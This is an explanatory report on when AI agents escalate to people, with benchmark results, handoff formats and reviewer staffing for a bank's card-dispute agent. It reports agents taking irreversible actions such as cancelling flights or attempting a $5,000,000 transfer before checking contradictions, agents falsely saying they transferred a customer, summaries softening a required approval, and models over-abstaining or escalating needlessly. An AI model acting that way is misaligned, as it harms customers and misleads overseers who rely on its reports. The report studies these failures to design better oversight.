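*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. Abstaining in this sense is broader than escalation, since the agent needn't transfer the case to anyone, but it requires the same judgment about when to stop.

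The pairs prevent a model from scoring well by always acting or always refusing, since either approach gets no pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should have stopped.

The two leading models make different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed but stopped correctly on only 65.4% of the others. Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and stopped correctly on 79.0%. A bank that compared only the headline scores would miss this difference, which matters a lot if wrong actions cost far more than reviews.

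Agents did worst on conflicting evidence, which is common in card disputes, and got only 28% of pairs right on average. Where the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's output. Some agents cancelled a flight before detecting that the customer's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

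The models also declined only slightly more often when an action would change something (63.0% of responses) than when the task was only a request for information (62.0%). A bank therefore can't assume that its agent will be more cautious before moving money, which strengthens the case for a trigger on such actions.

Newer models have a mixed record on stopping. Between generations, the Claude and Gemini models improved at stopping by 13 and 22 points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at completing tasks but worse at stopping. An upgrade could therefore increase the number of missed escalations even as the agent gets better at completing tasks.

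### Clinical agents

The difference between obvious and hidden emergencies matters most in medicine. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 1,200 scenarios with simulated patients. The models could book appointments, request refills and put patients in a queue for a video call. Even weak models reliably escalated clear emergencies, but the weakest triaged adequately in 32% of conversations, compared with 88% for the strongest. Triage counted as adequate if the model asked enough questions and recommended a suitable level of care.

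The hardest cases were routine requests from patients with complicated conditions. An agent might process a pharmacy change for someone with worsening symptoms without asking any clinical questions. Some of the weakest agents also recommended urgent care correctly but backed down when the patient objected. Vatanparvar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, fixed much of this without changing the model by writing clinical screening and safety principles into the agent's instructions. Pass rates rose to nearly 99% on all the qualities they measured.

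A triage score combines many things, so it doesn't show how many escalations an agent missed and how many it made needlessly. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios and varied each one by deleting a fact, adding an outdated summary, adding a contradiction, or delaying a warning sign. The model had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. They instructed it to look for these problems and told it that a missed escalation was worse than a needless one.

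Zheng and colleagues then added a layer of rules that could overrule the model. It searched the text for phrases that suggest contradictions, missing information or dangerous symptoms, and combined any matches with the model's stated confidence.

| Model | Missed, model alone | Missed, with rules | Needless, model alone | Needless, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97% | 16% | 0% | 15% |
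| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 16% | 0% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48% | 12% | 1% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46% | 16% | 2% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 24% | 2% | 7% |

The missed rates are shares of the 100 test cases that required escalation, and the needless rates are shares of the other 220. For the strongest model, the rules caught eight more cases that needed a person but also escalated twelve more that didn't. That is worthwhile if a missed escalation is five times as bad as a needless one, as Zheng and colleagues assumed, but not if the two are equally bad.

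These models are tiny by current standards, and a hospital would probably use something much better, but their failures are still informative because they resemble those Liu and colleagues saw in larger models. The small models often named the danger and then didn't act on it. One listed the symptoms of an overactive thyroid in a patient who wanted a refill of thyroid medication, then asked a clarifying question. The models' stated confidence averaged between 83% and 95% and barely differed between right and wrong decisions, and a rule based on confidence alone brought no improvement.

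The keyword rules also make mistakes. When Zheng and colleagues replaced 30 trigger phrases with other wording, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath", the rules caught none of them. One rule also mistook "pharmacy, lot number" for a mention of a numb arm, because it matched "arm" and "numb" inside longer words.

Telling a model to be careful can replace one kind of error with another. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested models on psychiatric cases that experts had sorted by whether the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis. Even with explicit permission to abstain, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases with insufficient evidence. One model did better on those cases but abstained on nearly 60% of the cases with sufficient evidence.

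Giving a model more options doesn't necessarily help. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, compared two versions of a Qwen model on 200 states of synthetic medical cases. One could only diagnose or abstain, while the other could diagnose, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. The extra options prevented 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses (44%) but also 43 of the 105 correct ones (41%), so the model was hardly better at withholding wrong diagnoses than correct ones.

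### Transfers in customer service

Many tests of customer-service agents build on tau-bench, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a written company policy. These tests need a definition of a bad transfer. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) counts a transfer as unnecessary if the agent could have completed or refused the request itself. In its example, a shopper wants a refund as a gift card after the exchange has already gone through with PayPal. The agent explains that it can't change this, which is enough to refuse the request, but then transfers the shopper anyway.

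Pressure from the customer can have the same effect. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), a passenger demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent correctly refuses, but when the passenger gets angry and asks for a supervisor, the agent gives in and transfers the case. *XYEval* treats this as a failure. But if the policy were to transfer anyone who asks for a person, the same transfer would be correct, and refusing it would be a missed escalation.

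An agent can also say it has transferred someone without doing so. The grading rules in *MemComposer* (2026) call this a fake transfer and count a handoff only if the agent used the transfer function. At the bank, a cardholder would be waiting for staff who had not been told about her, and a manager who read the chat would think she was in the queue.

### How graders decide that a case warranted escalation

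Software can tell from the log of the agent's actions whether a transfer happened, but someone has to judge whether it should have.

The test's author can build the answer into the case. Liu and colleagues did this by changing one thing in a task that was otherwise safe to complete. They then checked the action log and had a language model judge the agent's final reply. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, one author wrote all the labels and no clinician checked them. The researchers also accepted more than one action as correct in 62 of their 400 cases. When they left such cases out, the rules no longer helped their strongest model.

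The written policy may be unclear. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of tau-bench, reports that the original still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a single fixed answer. An agent that hands an unsolvable request to a person may be right to do so and still be marked as failing.

Expert judgment doesn't fully settle which cases a model should hand over. In *PatientAgentBench*, clinicians scored the same conversations on a five-point scale, and on triage they came within one point of each other only 70% of the time. Yang and Wu had diagnoses to check against but no agreed answer on when deferring was right. At least two of the three models they compared, GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the Qwen model, chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states, and the data don't show which chose well.

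Human grading is slow, so most large tests use language models as judges. Vatanparvar and colleagues used two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In 84% of cases, their triage scores came within one point of the clinicians' average. That is a loose standard, because a 2 from the clinicians (a fail) and a 3 from the judges (a pass) count as agreement. On average, though, the judges were about half a point stricter than the clinicians on triage. The judges were also the two top-ranked models in the test. They weren't told which model they were scoring, but they might still have given higher scores to answers that resembled their own.

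Results can change depending on which model acts as the judge. In *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of long healthcare tasks, a Claude judge agreed with human graders on 66 of 69 individual decisions. But when another model regraded three of the agents, the success rate of the best one dropped from 28.0% to 21.8%. Model judges may also fail to signal uncertainty. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that physicians abstained from grading more often as questions got harder, while the two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained.

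*SCOPE* directly measures how well models judge escalation in customer support. Under its narrow rule, a transfer is warranted once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, not counting messages that add new information. The 286 test conversations are split almost evenly between correct transfers, correct decisions not to transfer, missed escalations and needless ones. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of them correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%. A small, cheap model scored 56%, hardly better than guessing.

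Even 89% accuracy would produce mostly false alarms at the bank, because missed escalations are rare there. Suppose a judge with that accuracy reads the 9,200 contacts that the agent closed alone, 92 of which should have gone to a person. If it is equally accurate on those 92 and on the rest, it will find about 82 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. Only about one in thirteen flagged contacts would be a real missed escalation, and the bank would need people to work out which.

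## What should pass to the person along with the case?

Suppose the agent is right to escalate the disputed $180. The reviewer still needs to know what the cardholder wants, what the agent has already done and why it stopped. The reviewer has to search for anything the handoff leaves out, or ask the cardholder again, and may decide the case wrongly if the handoff contains a mistake.

### The contents of a good handoff

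A complete handoff adds deadlines to the minimal package described earlier. It has five parts:

- The customer's request in her own words, because a paraphrase may already contain the agent's misunderstanding.
- The work so far, including failed attempts and anything the agent changed. Without this, the reviewer might open the same dispute twice.
- The reason for escalating, with the evidence for it.
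- Whatever is still open, with deadlines.
- A suggested next step, labelled as a suggestion so that nobody mistakes it for a decision.

"Low confidence" is too vague a reason to give for a handoff. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* distinguishes between agents that are stuck, agents that doubt one of their assumptions, and agents that lack an ability the task requires, because each needs different help. If the bank's agent can't identify a merchant, a reviewer could suggest another way to search. If the agent suspects the customer forgot about a subscription, the reviewer could check that assumption. If only staff may grant the refund, the reviewer has to take over.

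*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for agents that repair software. A useful handoff describes the obstacle, the agent's progress, the help it needs, and the condition under which work can resume. In one test, an agent couldn't edit a program because it lacked permission to write to the folder. In its ticket, the agent listed the commands it had tried, asked for write access, and explained that work could resume once the files were writable.

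The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol, the draft logging standard from Shahid and colleagues, splits the same information between a handoff note and each task's record.

| Part | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Shahid and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | Word for word | In the task record | Supplied separately |
| Work so far | Successes, failures and current state | Summary and status | Completed edits, remaining work and checks |
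| Reason | Type of problem, with evidence | Blockers and policy limits | Failed operation, with the error message |
| Deadline | Not listed | In the task record | Not listed |
| Next step | Labelled suggestion | Next action | Specific request for help |

Only the protocol has a place for a deadline. A software repair can often wait, but if a bank has promised a customer an answer by Tuesday, the reviewer needs to know about that deadline.

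The protocol's note can be short because the tasks hold the rest of the information. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, a support lead finishes a night shift by passing on three tickets. One is waiting for the customer's reply, another is with the legal team, and the third has an AI draft that quotes an outdated shipping policy. The lead warns the next shift not to approve that draft. The AI could hardly have given this warning, because it was still using the old policy.

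### How the protocol records a handoff

Software called the Coordinator checks each message against the workspace's rules and adds accepted messages to a log. An agent that should not decide a case sends an abstention labeled with a reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority. The Coordinator logs the abstention and opens an escalation to a suitable person or group.

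To transfer work already under way, the current holder proposes a handoff that names the recipients and the tasks and includes a note. Once the recipient accepts it, the Coordinator reassigns the tasks. In an ordinary queue, the bank may know that the agent sent a case but not whether anyone took it. A separate acceptance step lets the bank find cases that nobody has picked up.

Acceptance doesn't show that the recipient understood the case, or even read it. Shahid and colleagues concede that their protocol can't stop a person from approving something unread. They leave pilots and comparative studies across industries to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the protocol reduces errors.

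The protocol also lets an agent ask a member of staff a question without handing off the case. The question has fixed answers, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody replies. For example, the agent might ask which of two orders a customer wants to cancel, then carry on with the answer. The bank would have to choose the defaults carefully, because if the question were "credit or refuse?" and the default was to refuse, a short-staffed night would produce a lot of refusals.

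### The disputed payment, cold and warm

In a cold transfer, the reviewer sees only this:

- Customer waiting. Topic: card payment. Transferred by the virtual assistant.

The reviewer has to ask the cardholder what happened, look up the payment, and ask about subscriptions, all of which the agent has done already. Nothing on the screen shows that the agent has opened a dispute.

In a warm transfer, the reviewer sees this:

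- Request, in her words: "I don't know what this $180 is and I want it back."
- Done so far: Found the payment, made on 1 December to a gym chain. Found three earlier payments of $15 to the same chain, the last in June. Opened a dispute on 4 December. Has neither credited nor refused the claim.
- Reason for escalating: The chain lists an active annual membership, but the cardholder says she cancelled in June. The agent estimates an 80% chance that refusing is correct, and the bank requires 95%. Links lead to the chain's record and to her message.
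- Still open: She is looking for the cancellation email. The agent promised her an answer by 5 p.m. on 8 December.
- Suggestion, not a decision: Credit the $180 provisionally and ask the chain for its cancellation records.

If the cold version adds four minutes to each of the bank's 800 daily cases, staff spend about 53 more hours a day on them, which is the work of nearly seven full-time employees. The cardholder may also leave something out when she explains the problem again.

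### Evidence from hospital shift changes

The best-known evidence that structured handoffs reduce harm comes from handoffs between people. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied doctors in training at nine paediatric hospitals in North America. The doctors learned the I-PASS format for handing over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the case so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

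Starmer and colleagues compared error rates before and after the change across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm that doctors could not have prevented barely changed (3.0 before, 2.8 after), which makes it less likely that the later patients were easier to treat. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

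The study had no separate control group, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also introduced workshops, observation with feedback, and a publicity campaign, so the format may not have caused the whole reduction.

How much of this would carry over to an AI agent is less clear. The agent can supply a summary and an action list, but none of the commercial products in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* appears to include the synthesis step. A bank could add a version of it by having reviewers write one sentence on what the customer disputes before the reviewers decide the case. Someone would still have to check that sentence, as the outgoing doctor does in I-PASS.

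### When an AI prepares the case for a physician

Google tested a medical version of this arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The study adapted a diagnostic chatbot called AMIE to question patients but leave diagnosis and treatment advice to a physician. A second AI agent checks each reply and removes any individual medical advice. After the conversation, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees these next to the full transcript, can edit the note and the draft, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

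Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor performed the same scenario with the AI, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three were barred from giving advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had prepared them, and independent physicians rated the results.

| Measure | AI | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
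|---|---|---|---|
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Record rated sufficient for later care | 80.0% | 53.3% | 75.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Reviewing the AI's cases took physicians about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because the AI's notes were much longer.

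The comparison favours the AI in some ways. The human clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and physicians in particular are used to giving advice while they take a history. The consultations were also simulated and took place entirely in text.

The physicians' review added little. Their edits failed to improve the AI's diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios, including 21.7% in which they made the diagnoses worse. Independent raters thought the physicians had not appropriately edited 43.3% of the AI's patient messages. Vedadi and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the reviewers lacked training and that they and the raters had different opinions. Whatever the reason, the study provides much stronger evidence that the AI can prepare a case than that a physician can improve it.

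In interviews, the reviewing physicians also complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient or escalate care. A bank's reviewer would have the same complaint if the handoff included no way to reach the cardholder.

Google has since tested its system with real patients instead of actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE took histories from patients with urgent concerns at an academic primary care practice and presented possible diagnoses to them. The overall quality of its diagnoses and management plans was similar to the physicians', although AMIE had no access to the patients' health records. The paper's conclusion calls for larger comparative studies. The study leaves open whether physicians make fewer mistakes when they receive an AI's summary.

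### How complete are the handoffs that agents write?

Chen and colleagues gave eight models programming tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove, and a tool for sending escalation tickets. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged that 74.1% of the 3,149 tickets it rated contained enough information for the recipient to act immediately, and that the other 25.9% needed clarification.

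Nearly every ticket fully described the obstacle, the help required and the condition for resuming. But 35.7% left out some of the agent's own progress, such as which edits it had finished or whether it had tested them. Almost all of the tickets that needed clarification had this gap. At the bank, the equivalent would be a handoff that explains the conflict over the gym membership but omits the dispute the agent has already opened. Chen and colleagues recommend that the escalation form include explicit prompts for saved changes, unfinished work and the results of any checks.

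Models that escalated often didn't necessarily write good tickets. Kimi K2.5 sent a ticket in 82.0% of these runs, but 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient. A small Qwen model sent one in 19.7% of runs, and 86.9% of its tickets were sufficient.

The judge saw only the task and the ticket, so it could rate how complete the ticket's account of the agent's work was, but not whether that account was true. A ticket that falsely reported a successful test could have scored well. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, was also one of the eight models tested, and its own tickets received the highest share of sufficient ratings. This raises the same doubt as the judges in *PatientAgentBench*.

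### When the summary is wrong

A false summary is more dangerous than an incomplete one, because the reviewer has no reason to ask for more. Suppose the cardholder wrote that she had cancelled in June and was looking for the gym's confirmation, but the agent wrote in its summary that she has no proof of cancellation. The reviewer sees an active membership and a customer without evidence, so refusing the claim looks reasonable. The bank then refuses the claim because of the agent's mistake and records the decision under the reviewer's name.

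An omission can have the same effect. In one simulated consultation in Vedadi and colleagues, the AI missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen. It then argued in its note that an inflamed gallbladder, which typically causes pain there, was less likely. A physician who read only the note would have found the argument consistent.

A summary can also weaken a rule. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes an experiment on this in handoffs between AI agents. One model sees the full record of a request, including who must approve it and which actions are forbidden. Another model then has to choose an action from a written handoff, without seeing the full policy. Under the experiment's baseline rules, the second model must choose a safe alternative if the handoff states an explicit blocker, but not if it only gives a caveat. If "needs a manager's approval" becomes "a manager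 may wish to look at this", the recipient can follow its instructions and still do something forbidden. A hurried person reading the same summary could easily make that mistake too.

The most obvious remedy is to attach the transcript. The physicians in Google's study had it on the same screen as the note, and the researchers' qualitative review found that they consistently corrected invented details. But every physician had the transcript, so the study doesn't show how much it helped. If reading it added three minutes per case, the bank would need another 40 staff hours a day, or five more people.

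Linking each important statement to its source makes checking faster. The reviewer could click on "no proof of cancellation" and see what the cardholder wrote. But links don't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no link. For refusals and other decisions that could do serious harm, the bank would do better to require the whole transcript.

Another remedy is to let ordinary software fill in whatever the bank's systems already record. *Handoff Debt* (2026) describes a handoff for coding agents in which one part lists the changed files and the latest test result from the machine's records, and a separate part contains the previous agent's understanding of the problem, its remaining doubts and its recommendation. The bank's software could likewise supply the amount, the date, the status of the dispute and any credit. The agent could then no longer misreport those facts, but it could still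 misreport what the cardholder told it.

The bank could also hide the agent's suggestion until the reviewer has recorded a decision. This is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. But if the agent wrongly reports that the cardholder has no proof, the reviewer may well refuse her claim even without seeing a suggestion, so the reviewer would need the transcript too. Google's study can't show whether hiding the suggestion works, because the physicians saw the AI's diagnosis and draft message from the start.

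### What to leave out

Privacy law is a reason to limit what the handoff includes, even though accuracy is a reason to pass on everything. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. The reviewer needs the cardholder's identity, the disputed payment and any related payments. The handoff should leave out the cardholder's unrelated purchases and last year's conversation about a mortgage.

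The limits should be stricter when the agent passes part of the work to another AI agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends sending only what the task requires and generally leaving out personal data, internal reasoning and unfinished drafts. It also recommends always including an identifier that links the work to the original case. For instance, an agent that looks up a merchant's trading name needs the text on the card statement but not the cardholder's name.

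Sensitive details are harder, because some should change how staff handle the case. In another example from Shahid and colleagues, a motor insurance customer mentions that the crash happened on the way to a parent's funeral. The agent's handoff briefly flags a recent bereavement, which sends the claim to a senior handler within four hours. The handler learns enough to treat the customer properly without receiving everything the customer said about the death.

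Entries can be added to the protocol's log but never changed or deleted, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it. This can conflict with the GDPR, which gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Shahid and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive content in separate encrypted storage and putting only a reference and a hash in the log, where the hash is a short code computed from the content that changes if anyone alters the content. They acknowledge that the draft doesn't fully solve the conflict.

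The same approach works for the transcript. The bank can give the reviewer a link that only authorised staff can open, instead of copying the conversation into every ticket. The bank then has to keep the transcript for as long as the case might be disputed. In one of Shahid and colleagues' scenarios, a customer contests a payment after a support bot misstates the refund policy. The AI provider keeps the bot's original draft for only thirty days, and the business has no other record of it.

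## Can the person who receives the case catch the error?

A reviewer who receives the facts of the disputed $180 in a good handoff can still approve a wrong refusal. The bank largely determines the reviewer's error rate, e, through the people it hires, the time it gives them and the behaviour it rewards, although its cost rule treats e as a given.

### What a reviewer needs

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft issued for consultation in June, calls oversight meaningful only when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Ability depends on information, time and competence.

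The reviewer needs the transcript, the merchant's record, and an account of how the agent tends to fail. If the agent often mistakes a renewed gym membership for fraud, the reviewer should know that before starting.

The time a case needs varies a lot. A forgotten subscription might take three minutes, and a stolen card with forty transactions might take an hour. A manager who holds every case to the average time takes time away from the cases that need it most.

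Reviewers need to be competent to handle the escalated cases, which are probably harder than ordinary ones, as they were for the stronger model in Shaikh's experiment. A new employee who does well on ordinary disputes may struggle with the ones the agent couldn't settle. Some laws also set competence requirements for reviewers.

Authority means the reviewer can credit the account without asking anyone. If the bank requires a manager's signature to override the agent but not to accept its decision, it makes agreeing with the agent easier than correcting it.

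The bank can also punish overrides without meaning to. Suppose accepting the agent's suggestion takes 6 minutes and overriding it takes 16, because the reviewer has to collect evidence and write a reason. With about 330 minutes of casework in a day, a reviewer who accepts everything finishes 55 cases. A careful colleague who overrides one in five finishes 41 and comes last in the weekly ranking. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. For the bank, that would mean rechecking a sample of each reviewer's cases, including ones where the reviewer agreed with the agent.

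### A named person or a team

If the agent sends a case to "the card disputes team", each member can assume that someone else will take it, and later nobody may be able to say who weighed the evidence. If the agent sends it to a named person instead, that person knows the case is theirs, an auditor knows whom to ask, and the cardholder can dispute the decision with them. The bank also needs a deputy for each named person so that cases don't wait while that person is on holiday.

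In its draft, the Financial Stability Board suggests that firms keep responsibility matrices, which are tables of who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. It also says that staff who did not design a system should monitor it after launch, so that the monitoring is more objective.

Naming a person can put the blame on someone who barely controls the system. Suppose a reviewer works through 41 cases a day from summaries that the agent wrote, under a time target that a manager set. One summary leaves out the cardholder's cancellation, and the reviewer approves a wrong refusal. The log shows the reviewer's name, although the reviewer didn't write the summary, choose the threshold or set the target. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

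The bank can reduce this risk by making two people accountable for different things. The reviewer is accountable for the decision on the case, given what was on the screen and the time available. The head of card disputes is accountable for the threshold, the staffing and the quality of the summaries. The log has to record what the reviewer saw and how long they had, or investigators will find only the reviewer's name.

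### How many reviewers the bank needs

The earlier estimate of 17 people assumed ten minutes per case and eight-hour shifts without breaks. Suppose that good handoffs cut the average to eight minutes. The daily work is then

800 × 8 minutes = 6,400 minutes, or about 107 hours

After breaks, meetings and training, a reviewer might have 6.5 hours a day for casework. If the bank plans for reviewers to be busy for 85% of that time, each one does about 5.5 hours of casework, so 107 hours of casework requires 20 reviewers at work each day. To keep the queue open all week, with each reviewer working five days out of seven, the bank needs 28 reviewers on the payroll, or 32 if holidays and sickness take up 12% of their working days.

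The bank pays staff to be idle 15% of the time because cases arrive unevenly. Staff can't save unused time from a quiet period for the next rush, and a team with little spare time takes very long to clear a backlog.

Queueing theory gives the size of the effect. Let ρ be the utilisation. If cases arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait for a single reviewer is

8 minutes × ρ/(1 − ρ)

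For a team of n reviewers who share one queue, the average wait is C × 8/(n × (1 − ρ)) minutes, where C is the chance that all of them are busy when a case arrives. As ρ approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

| Utilisation | Chance that all 20 reviewers are busy | Average wait with 20 reviewers | Average wait with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
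| 85% | 39% | 1 minute | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 55% | 2 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 95% | 76% | 6 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 95% | 38 minutes | 13 hours |

From the top row to the bottom one, the workload grows by about a sixth, but the team's average wait grows 37-fold. This can happen if just three of the bank's 20 reviewers are off sick, because the other 17 are then busy 97% of the time. If four are off, cases arrive faster than the rest can review them, and the queue grows until someone comes back.

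The last column shows why nights are difficult. If 80 of the 800 cases arrive between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., that is ten an hour. One reviewer can finish 7.5 an hour, so the bank needs two, and the queue grows whenever one takes a break. The night staff also need the authority to decide. If only a day manager can unblock a card, a customer whose card is blocked at midnight waits until morning, however quickly someone answers.

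Suppose a data breach at a large shop doubles the escalations to 1,600 for one day. Even with no idle time, the 20 reviewers can finish only 975. The other 625 carry over, and because a normal day has room for only 175 extra cases, clearing them takes four more days. The bank can also cause a surge itself. If a model upgrade raises the escalation rate from 8% to 10%, the team receives 1,000 cases a day and never catches up.

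The bank should decide in advance what happens to a case that nobody reaches in time. A provisional credit costs money, but the bank can usually reverse it. If the agent's proposed refusal takes effect when the deadline passes, the cases that reviewers miss on the busiest days are refused without human review. Managers will also be tempted to cut the time per case, so it is important to know how well people check an AI's work before that time is cut.

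### How often people follow a wrong suggestion

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) describes bank leaders' fear that bored workers will miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, describes two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias. People make errors of commission when they accept something wrong that the AI produced, and errors of omission when they fail to notice a problem that the AI missed. At the bank, a reviewer might approve a mistaken refusal, or overlook a second suspicious payment because the agent's summary doesn't mention it.

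Some of the most worrying figures come from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports the results in the first two columns below, and the third column combines them, weighted by the number of cases.

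| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. The inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion, and the very experienced ones did about as well as if they had. If the bank's reviewers performed like the very experienced group, e would be 29%, and the cost rule would lower the escalation threshold from 95% to 66%. The bank shouldn't use the 29% figure, because rating a mammogram is a different job from checking a gym membership, but it also shouldn't assume that e is 3%.

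Other studies report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their estimates. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important cutoff 67 times. They were right to switch 29 times, but the other 38 times (about 7% of all assessments) they replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

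*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the US public switched from their first answer to incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, while cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The 7% in pathology is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The radiology figures cover only cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. The bank needs the second kind of figure, because it has to know what share of the agent's mistakes reviewers catch when those mistakes reach them. If the agent is wrong in 2% of the cases they review and they miss every mistake, the bank could still truthfully report that reviewers wrongly agree with the agent in only 2% of cases.

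The timing of the AI's suggestion may also matter. The pathologists and cadets answered before they saw the AI's answer, while the radiologists saw its suggestion along with the images. This fits the earlier proposal to hide the agent's suggestion until the reviewer has recorded a decision, although the tasks differ too much for the comparison to prove anything.

Under time pressure, the pathologists gave in to wrong advice about as often as before, but their estimates ended up further from the truth. The evidence is weak because, after filtering the data, the researchers had too little left for anything beyond descriptive statistics. Still, it suggests that a bank that cuts its reviews from eight minutes to four could see worse mistakes even if their number stays the same.

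The evidence for the effect of effort is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer at the bank who can accept with one click but has to fill in a form to override has the same incentive to leave an error uncorrected.

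Telling reviewers that advice comes from a machine may not help much. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate under either label. The wrong advice itself therefore seems to be part of the problem, so the bank should expect reviewers to make similar mistakes with a colleague's bad summary.

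People who plan AI systems often have to guess how well reviewers will do. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to find mistakes in US food-benefit payments. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that people correct 80% of those, so together they fix 64%. In the simulation, raising the human correction rate from 60% to 100% increased the number of jurisdictions that reached the target from 17 to 21, and raising the AI's detection rate over the same range had the same effect. But nobody measured the 80% correction rate, and it looks optimistic beside the radiology results.

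### When staff lose practice

Reviewers also have to stay good at the work. The agent handles 9,200 contacts a day, including nearly all of the easy ones, which new staff used to learn on. After a few years, the bank may have reviewers who have never investigated a dispute from the beginning. They would struggle to judge the agent's investigations or to take over when it fails.

The Financial Stability Board named the loss of workers' skills as a risk of AI in its final report in October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The best-known measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find polyps. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational,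 so other changes at the centres, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the drop. The comparison also covered only a few months on either side, which would be a short time to lose a skill.

Each day, the bank could give its reviewers 50 random contacts that the agent has already closed and have them decide each one without seeing what the agent did. At eight minutes each, this would take just under seven hours a day, so the bank would need a little more than one extra reviewer. Staff would practise on whole cases, including easy ones, and the bank would get some of the known answers it needs to set its threshold.

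### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks the problem goes beyond tired or untrained reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm. The evidence suggested that people can't do what these policies ask of them.

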